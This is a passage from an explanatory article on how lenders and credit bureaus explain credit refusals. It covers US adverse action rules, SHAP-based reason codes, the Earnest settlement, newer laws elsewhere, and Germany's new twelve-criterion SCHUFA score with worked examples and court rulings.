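The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on it. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe" the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because it would puzzle her. The reasons must therefore be faithful, in the sense used earlier, even when that makes them less plausible.

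The duty is limited in other ways. The lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, and according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help. Nor does it have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Our applicant with 400 points, who has low debt but no regular income or long credit history, could receive a notice listing only "income" and "length of credit history". She would know what to check in her file, but not that a regular income, combined with her low debt, would have raised her score to 800 and got her the loan.

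Many lenders combine a score with other steps, and the reasons they give for a refusal must come from the step the applicant failed. A lender that automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy. If a score is borderline and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. A lender that runs SHAP only on its scoring model would miss any reason that came from another step.

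The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score in refusing someone to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent enquiries. Applicants therefore get some information about scores the lender bought from someone else, which was missing in the German SCHUFA case. But the key factors explain only the score and not the refusal itself, and according to the commentary, disclosing them does not satisfy the ECOA.

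### Drawing reasons from a point score

The commentary also describes how to find the principal reasons when each factor has its own points. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and names the factors on which she fell furthest short. The lender can average over all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either.

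The toy lender's 200 extra points don't belong to a single factor, so we'll use the additive version from earlier, which starts at 250 points and adds 300 for a regular income, 200 for low debt and 100 for a long credit history. A different applicant has none of these and scores 250. The only applicants just above the pass mark of 600 have a regular income, a long credit history and high debt, and they score 650.

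| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular income | 0 | 150 | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Low debt | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Long credit history | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

If the lender gives two reasons, they are income and debt under the first comparison, and income and credit history under the second. The commentary accepts both methods, so the law lets the lender choose the baseline.

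For an additive score, these shortfalls are the Shapley values against the same comparison group, with the signs reversed. SHAP can therefore be seen as extending a method that regulators already accept. But when features interact, as they do in the original toy formula, income has no separate score, so nobody can check whether its SHAP value is "substantially similar" to the official result.

### From hundreds of features to four reasons

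*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes two steps that lenders take with a complex model. First, they find the features that raised an applicant's predicted risk, often by comparing the applicant with one or more approved borrowers. Then they translate those features into reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

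The translation is often automatic, but it follows choices the lender made in advance. A model may have separate features for mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and one code can cover all three. This makes the notice easier to read and reveals less about the lender's methods. It also discards information, and the loss is greater when the model has hundreds of features.

Blattner and colleagues tested the first step in a joint project of FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, and researchers at Stanford. They trained models on credit bureau records of people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012 to predict serious default within two years. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features, while two complex ones, a boosted-tree model and a larger neural network, used 652. The boosted trees had an AUC of 0.87, against 0.82 for the logistic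 regression.

The researchers then selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Five companies that sell explanation tools each named four features behind every refusal, and the researchers did the same with four open-source setups. Nobody knew the true reasons, so they used two indirect tests of fidelity:

- *Nearest neighbour.* Find another applicant who closely matches the refused one on the four named features. If the model would accept the neighbour, something else must have mattered.
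- *Perturbation.* Change the four features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and see how far her predicted risk falls.

Four of the nine setups used SHAP to identify the features that had raised the predicted risk most. The table compares their average results with those of the three LIME setups and of features picked at random.

| | Neighbours accepted, complex models (lower is better) | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Approved after the change, complex models (higher is better) | Approved after the change, logistic regression |
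|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Random features | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP did far better than LIME, which barely beat random features. On the logistic regression, SHAP did better on one test and LIME on the other.

The ranking method also mattered. Two other SHAP setups ranked features by the size of their values, ignoring the sign, so they could pick a feature that had counted in the applicant's favour. On the complex models, 15% to 24% of their neighbours were accepted. Two of the three LIME setups also ignored the sign, which may explain part of LIME's poor result but can't explain all of it, because even the best LIME setup had 20% of neighbours accepted.

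A tool can pass the nearest-neighbour test even when it names a feature the model ignores. Suppose it names the salary account, which the toy lender's formula doesn't use. Nobody without a salary account has a regular income, so the lender refuses all the neighbours too, and the tool passes. The perturbation test would catch this error, because changing only the account does not change the score. Blattner and colleagues also changed the features most closely correlated with the named ones. On the complex models, the features named by the four best SHAP setups always had a larger effect than their correlates, while those named by LIME did in just over half of the comparisons.

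Even good tools often gave different explanations for the same refusal. On the complex models, two of the four best SHAP setups agreed on an average of 1.8 of the 4 features. Blattner and colleagues report that grouping related features removes much of this disagreement, but grouping them by the kind of information, such as loan balance or late payments, raised agreement only to about 2.3 of 4. Grouping by loan product raised it to 3.1, but with just four groups, much of that agreement could be due to chance. Two lenders with the same model and equally good software could therefore send the same applicant different reasons.

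The companies also had to find changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. For the logistic regression, their suggestions worked for 80% of applicants and involved about eight changes each. For the boosted trees, they worked for 36% and involved an average of 62 changes, a quarter of which were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. Across the models, the changes suggested to roughly a third of applicants involved none of the features that the same company had cited as reasons for the refusal. The ECOA doesn't require a notice to give good advice, and these results suggest that a correct list of the principal reasons can be poor advice.

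These results support careful use of SHAP for the first step. They don't show that the notices people receive are accurate, because the credit bureau had masked the names of some features and the researchers couldn't test the translation into reason codes.

### Federal guidance after 2025

In May 2022 the CFPB (2022) confirmed in a circular that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. According to Blattner and colleagues, the CFPB also used the circular to remind lenders to validate any method that only approximates their model. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders that use AI may not rely on its checklist of sample reasons when those reasons don't accurately identify why they refused someone.

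Neither circular is still in effect. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, counts 67 documents withdrawn that day and advises lawyers on how to keep using them in court. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports that the agency described guidance as generally non-binding and was also reducing enforcement to what statutes require.

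The duty itself remains because it comes from the ECOA and Regulation B. In August 2026, the commentary still required the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender used. The regulation also says that "proper use" of the sample forms is enough, but ticking an inaccurate reason is hard to defend as proper use. Lenders no longer have an explicit warning and are under less pressure to do what it said, but they still may not guess at the reasons.

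Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main amendments to the regulation, in force since 21 July 2026, and none concerns adverse action notices. The most important removes disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group disproportionately and without good reason. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the ECOA. If they do accept it, applicants will lose a protection that adverse action notices can't replace, because each notice explains only a single refusal.

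### What went wrong at Earnest

States can still act. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used AI models to assess applicants. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges several violations, including inaccurate adverse action notices. Earnest denied them all, and no court ruled on them.

According to the allegations, employees who declined an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational factors that the models used, such as the applicant's type of degree and their college's average default rate. If the true reason wasn't on the menu, the employee picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring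 model had declined the application, without any insight into the scoring model.

The alleged failure was in the second step, which Blattner and colleagues couldn't test, so a better attribution method would not have fixed the menu. A lender with a simple point score could make the same mistake. The settlement requires Earnest to document its algorithmic decisions and to keep the inputs and the model's prediction for each application. An investigator could use those records to rerun a decision and compare the result with the notice.

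### Newer laws in the states, Britain and South Korea

Colorado's AI law of 2024 extended the American approach beyond credit. Its original text required companies to state the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care, and to let people correct the data and appeal. In 2025 legislators delayed the law until 30 June 2026 to allow time for revisions, so the 2024 wording may no longer match the current duties.

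Rules from California's privacy regulator let people request an explanation of an automated decision, including the system's logic and how it led to the outcome in their case. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. Loan applicants may gain less than job applicants, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial laws already cover.

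The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restrictions on automated decisions inherited from the GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, companies have had more freedom to make significant decisions without human involvement, unless those decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. Companies must still give people information about such decisions and let them respond, contest the outcome and get a human to intervene.

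South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines. It counts loan screening among "high-impact" uses of AI. People affected can ask for a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, but only as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. A lender whose model is hard to explain could try to use that limit as an excuse, whereas the American rules contain no exception for such models.

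### A duty to give reasons or a right to ask for them

When the law imposes a duty to explain, people receive an explanation even if they don't suspect a mistake. If a clerk left our applicant's income off the file, an American notice that lists "income" would alert her without her having to ask. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes notices as part of a wider system that lets people act on decisions based on inaccurate data. If the applicant had only a right to request an explanation, she would have to know about it and think it worth using. The ECOA weakens the advantage of a duty by letting a lender send only an invitation to request the reasons.

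A duty to explain also covers every refusal, so lenders automate the explanations, which tend to be a few standard phrases. A right to an explanation produces fewer of them, but each can be more detailed. CK, the customer refused a €10 phone contract, was entitled to learn how the company had used her data, which a standard phrase such as "length of residence" would not have told her. But she had to take her case through the Austrian courts to the CJEU to establish that she had this right.

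A lender could, at little cost, send the principal reasons with every refusal and, on request, the data used, the comparison group and the effect of changing each entry. The reasons would help people find errors, and the additional information would let them or a regulator check whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

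## What happened when Germany's largest credit bureau simplified its score?

SCHUFA, the credit bureau in the first of the two EU judgments, holds data on about 68 million people in Germany, nearly the whole adult population. It started calculating scores in a new way on 17 March 2026, according to *The new SCHUFA score*, a customer guide from the bank BBVA. The new score adds up points for twelve criteria, and anyone can look up how many points each one is worth. It replaces a general score and six industry-specific scores, according to *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, a post on the technology blog mobiFlip.

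It is unclear how much simpler the new score is. PwC Legal writes that the twelve criteria replaced about 250 data points, but BIIA, a trade association for information companies, writes that SCHUFA chose the twelve from 250 possible criteria. If so, the old scores may have used far fewer than 250.

SCHUFA gives two reasons for the change. Consumers take out more small loans and use more comparison sites than they did in 2016, when it introduced the previous generation of scores, and they want transparency and control over their data. SCHUFA doesn't mention predictive accuracy in this account, so we can't tell from the reform whether a lender loses accuracy by switching to a readable model.

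### One person's score

Suppose a tenant in her twenties has always paid her bills. She has had a current account with an overdraft for four years and a credit card for 18 months. She moved eight months ago. In the past year she opened a second account, and two online shops checked her record, some months apart, before letting her pay by invoice.

*Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists SCHUFA's values for instalment loans and for credit lines, which let people borrow up to a limit as needed. The other values come from SCHUFA's own descriptions of the criteria.

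| Criterion | Possible points | Her file | Her points | Below the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | none | 264 | 0 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 4 years | 23 | 46 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 18 months | 23 | 58 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 8 months | 6 | 88 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | none | 36 | 0 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | 1 | 82 | 35 |
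| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | 2 | 71 | 28 |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 0–66 | none | 66 | 0 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | no loan | 61 | 0 |
| Status of instalment loans | 0–19 | no loan | 9 | 10 |
| Real estate loan | 0–55 | none | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | done | 38 | 0 |
| **Total** | 100–999 | | **679** | **320** |

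The twelve maximum values add up to 999. A score of 679 puts her in the class that SCHUFA calls "acceptable", which runs from 642 to 708. According to mobiFlip, "good" starts at 709 and "excellent" at 776, and about 62% of people with a score are in the top class.

### What she can work out from the table

No two criteria share points, so she doesn't need SHAP to divide points between them. She can also calculate what her score would have been if her file had been different. Without the second account, she would have had 714 points and a "good" score. With one fewer inquiry from a shop, she would have had 707, two points short of "good". Inquiries stop counting after twelve months, so if she applies for nothing else and keeps paying her bills, she will have at least 742 points in a year.

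A short list of reasons would probably not tell her this. If a lender named the four criteria on which she is furthest below the maximum, it would list her address, her credit card, the missing real estate loan and her oldest bank contract. She would have to wait many years or buy property to get full marks for these. The inquiries, which lower her score only for a year, come fifth and sixth.

The table also lets borrowers check SCHUFA's advice to take out one large loan rather than several small ones. A borrower who takes out three new instalment loans in a year gets 0 of the 66 points for new loans, but she gets all 61 points for the remaining term if each loan runs for no more than three years. If she takes out one large loan that runs for seven years, she gets 0 of those 61 points. The large loan would therefore leave her at most five points better off, and could easily leave her worse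 off.

Some actions change more than one criterion. SCHUFA gives 55 points for a real estate loan because people with such loans default less often and because the bank has checked their finances in detail. But someone who has rented the same flat for 20 years and moves into a house bought with such a loan loses all 94 points for her address while gaining those 55, so her score initially falls by 39.

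A first credit card also lowers the score at first. SCHUFA gives people without a card 24 points, on the grounds that they pose no credit risk. A new card earns nothing for six months, then 14 points, then 23 after a year. Our tenant, whose card is 18 months old, has one point less than if she had never had one. While the card was new, having it lowered her score by 24 points, and applying for it lowered her score by another 35 if she had no other inquiries. The card will earn her 59 points after five years, but someone who wants a loan next month is better off waiting to get one.

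### What the points don't explain

She can see from the table that her recent move lowered her score by 88 points, but not why an old address should be worth 94. SCHUFA explains that people who have lived somewhere for only a short time are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. It doesn't say how much more likely they are, or whether moving itself causes the difficulties. People may move because they have separated from a partner or lost a job, but someone who moves for a better job also gets zero points. Publishing the points explains how the model works, but she would need the data behind them to judge whether 94 is reasonable.

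She also can't tell how risky SCHUFA thinks she is. The old scores were percentages, and SCHUFA dropped them "for the sake of clarity". Points are easier to add up, but 679 points don't correspond to any published chance of default.

People with a recent inquiry from a debt collector can't reproduce their own score, because SCHUFA says such an inquiry lowers the score for twelve months but doesn't say by how many points. People with an unpaid default that a company has reported get no score, and companies that ask about them learn only that one or more defaults are open. Once they have paid, they get 100 points for the criterion on defaults, then 135 after one year and 152 after two. After three years, SCHUFA deletes the settled default and they get the full 264 points, 112 more than the day before.

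SCHUFA calculates no score for someone who has no bank contract and has been known to it for less than six months. If it has known her for longer but she still has no bank contract, it calculates a score but warns the company requesting the score that it has little information about her. A lender could refuse her because of that warning, which has no points attached.

SCHUFA chose the points using data that people may not know it has. In July 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA kept an archive of millions of outdated records, used them to develop its models, and left them out when people asked for their data. SCHUFA replied that it needed the records to develop scoring methods scientifically. In October it announced that it would tell people what the archive contained about them.

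### An exact explanation of a score the bank may not use

SCHUFA advertises that people and companies see the same score for the first time, so that a customer can talk to her bank adviser on an equal footing. But Jäger reported in April 2026 that only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business partners would use the new score at first, that SCHUFA expected half to use it by the end of the year, and that banks would not use it until 2028.

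Until then, our tenant could work out her 679 points correctly and still not know why her bank refused her, because the bank may have used an old score with different weights. SCHUFA writes that inquiries count for about 40% of the old bank score and about 20% of the new one. Her three recent inquiries might therefore have hurt her much more at the bank than the table suggests. She also can't convert one score into the other. PwC Legal warns that an old score of 98.5% doesn't become 985 points.

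This problem comes from the transition, not from the new score, which is about as easy to explain as a score can be. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, whom Jäger interviewed, also criticises the transition because people can't tell which score a company is using or how it came about. A bank could largely solve this by stating in its refusal letter which score it used.

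A company that uses the new score may still refuse someone for other reasons. SCHUFA points out that companies make the decisions and also consider factors such as income, and each company can set its own threshold anywhere on the scale. So the table fully explains the score for most people, but it doesn't explain why a company refused someone.

### Complaints about the new score

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) collects complaints that people brought to German consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. vzbv, the national federation of these centres, warns that the cases are especially striking ones and can't show how common the problems are.

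Many of the people had seen their score get worse when the new system started, although their finances had not changed. One said that the old system had upgraded him and that his score fell sharply in the new one a day later. Several could not find out why. The published points show how a new score is calculated, but explaining why it differs from the old score would require the old formula too. Some who wrote to SCHUFA received only general remarks about the method, and one got no reply.

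One man complained that he had more than €300,000 available at any time, no debts, and a score of 695. The table explains his score, since none of the twelve criteria measures savings or income. Because the score is readable, he can see that SCHUFA didn't consider his money and can show a lender his bank statement, but no correction of his file would raise the score.

Another man wanted to correct the date from which SCHUFA counted his time at his address. SCHUFA asked for an official certificate of registration, which he would have had to pay for, and didn't tell him where its date came from. If SCHUFA recorded eight months for someone in his tenth year at an address, he would lose 57 points. Before SCHUFA published the table, someone with such an error would have had trouble telling whether correcting it was worth the fee.

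People also objected that the score penalises sensible behaviour, such as moving to a cheaper bank. Suppose someone replaces her only bank contract, a 20-year-old current account, with an account that has lower fees. If SCHUFA immediately stopped counting the old account, she would lose 69 points for its age and 35 for the new contract, 104 in total. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on solutions for people who switch. SCHUFA has also softened the penalty for shopping around by counting several account or card inquiries within 28 days as one.

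Some people told the advice centres that they felt forced to plan their contracts around the score. A person who stays with an expensive bank for this reason improves her score but has less money left to repay her debts. Rudin expects a well-designed score to have the opposite effect.

### Young people and people who move

SCHUFA says that age is not one of the score's criteria, but three of the criteria measure how long someone has had an address, a bank contract or a credit card, and together they are worth up to 244 points. A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA treats the normal circumstances of his age as risk factors. mobiFlip's author argues that the score measures a person's biography rather than whether they pay reliably today.

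According to Jäger, SCHUFA replies that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "excellent" score, that the age of an address or account isn't the only factor, and that scores can improve quickly. We can check the second claim with a 22-year-old who opened an account with an overdraft at 18, moved eight months ago, and has never missed a payment. He has passed an identity check, has no credit card or loans, and no company has asked about him in the past year. He scores 743, which is "good" but 33 points short of "excellent".

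His case partly supports each side. A lack of history doesn't necessarily mean a bad score for a young person, but this applicant has done nothing wrong and can reach the top class only by waiting or by getting a real estate loan. Young people also seem to do worse than others. By SCHUFA's own figures, about 82% of all people with a score are in the top two classes, compared with two thirds of those aged 18 to 25.

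The criteria may still predict defaults well. SCHUFA knows less about people with a short history, and a bureau that ignored this might have to judge everyone more cautiously. But to decide whether the burden on young people is justified, we would need to compare the default rates of young and older people who have the same score of 743 points. The points alone don't show these rates, just as the published rule lists for predicting rearrest didn't show their unequal error rates.

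### When SCHUFA owes someone an explanation

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on SCHUFA's explanations of its old scores (cases I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). According to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it rated them, which companies it had told in the past twelve months, and exactly how it had calculated their scores. They found its answers opaque and sued. In 2025 a higher regional court in Dresden ruled that SCHUFA should have told them how much weight each factor carried.

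The Federal Court of Justice overturned that decision because the Dresden court had not established whether the scores had harmed the four people. The Federal Court read the EU judgments as granting this kind of explanation only to people significantly affected by their score. Someone who is curious about her score, or who wants to prepare for a loan application, therefore can't demand such an explanation under these rules.

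It would be hard for her to prove what happened inside a bank, but the court accepted timing as evidence. Suppose SCHUFA sends our tenant's score to a phone company on Monday and the company refuses her a contract on Thursday. She only needs to show that the two events happened close together. The company might have refused her for another reason, such as her income, but she can't know that, so it seems fair not to make her prove the connection.

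The four cases now go back to Dresden, where the plaintiffs can try to show that a contract fell through soon after SCHUFA reported on them. If they succeed, SCHUFA can't defend its original answers, which the Federal Court of Justice agreed were inadequate because they didn't make clear how SCHUFA calculated the scores. SCHUFA nevertheless welcomed the ruling, which it said confirmed its practice on central points.

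Because of the requirement of harm, an applicant cannot demand an explanation when it would be most useful, before she applies and while she can still correct an error without having lost anything. She can, however, ask for a free copy of her data then, which would show a wrong address or a default she has already paid. For the new score, she can then add up the points herself. The ruling therefore matters most for the old scores, whose weights SCHUFA has not published in this way and which banks may keep using until 2028.

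### The new scoring law

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act applies from 20 November 2026. It came with the German law that implements the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, and vzbv describes it as the country's first comprehensive legal basis for credit scoring, with requirements on transparency and the data a score may use. Reuters reports that it obliges SCHUFA to explain how it calculates scores, and that people don't first have to show that they lost a loan or a tenancy. The Federal Court of Justice couldn't apply it in October because it was not yet in force.

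Our tenant could then ask, without waiting for a refusal, how her bank's old-style score came about. This is not certain, because vzbv notes that people will still enforce their individual rights under the GDPR. A company could argue that the GDPR's conditions, including the requirement of harm, still apply to those claims. Reuters also leaves open whether the new law will lead to further disputes.

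vzbv is unsure whether the law will reliably cover every score that companies buy from outside, and asks how it will stop features unrelated to payment from putting people at an unfair disadvantage. It also wants a way to take hardship and individual circumstances into account. A published table can't do this, since it gives the same points to everyone with the same entries. The man with €300,000 in savings would need a person at the bank who is willing to look beyond his 695 points.
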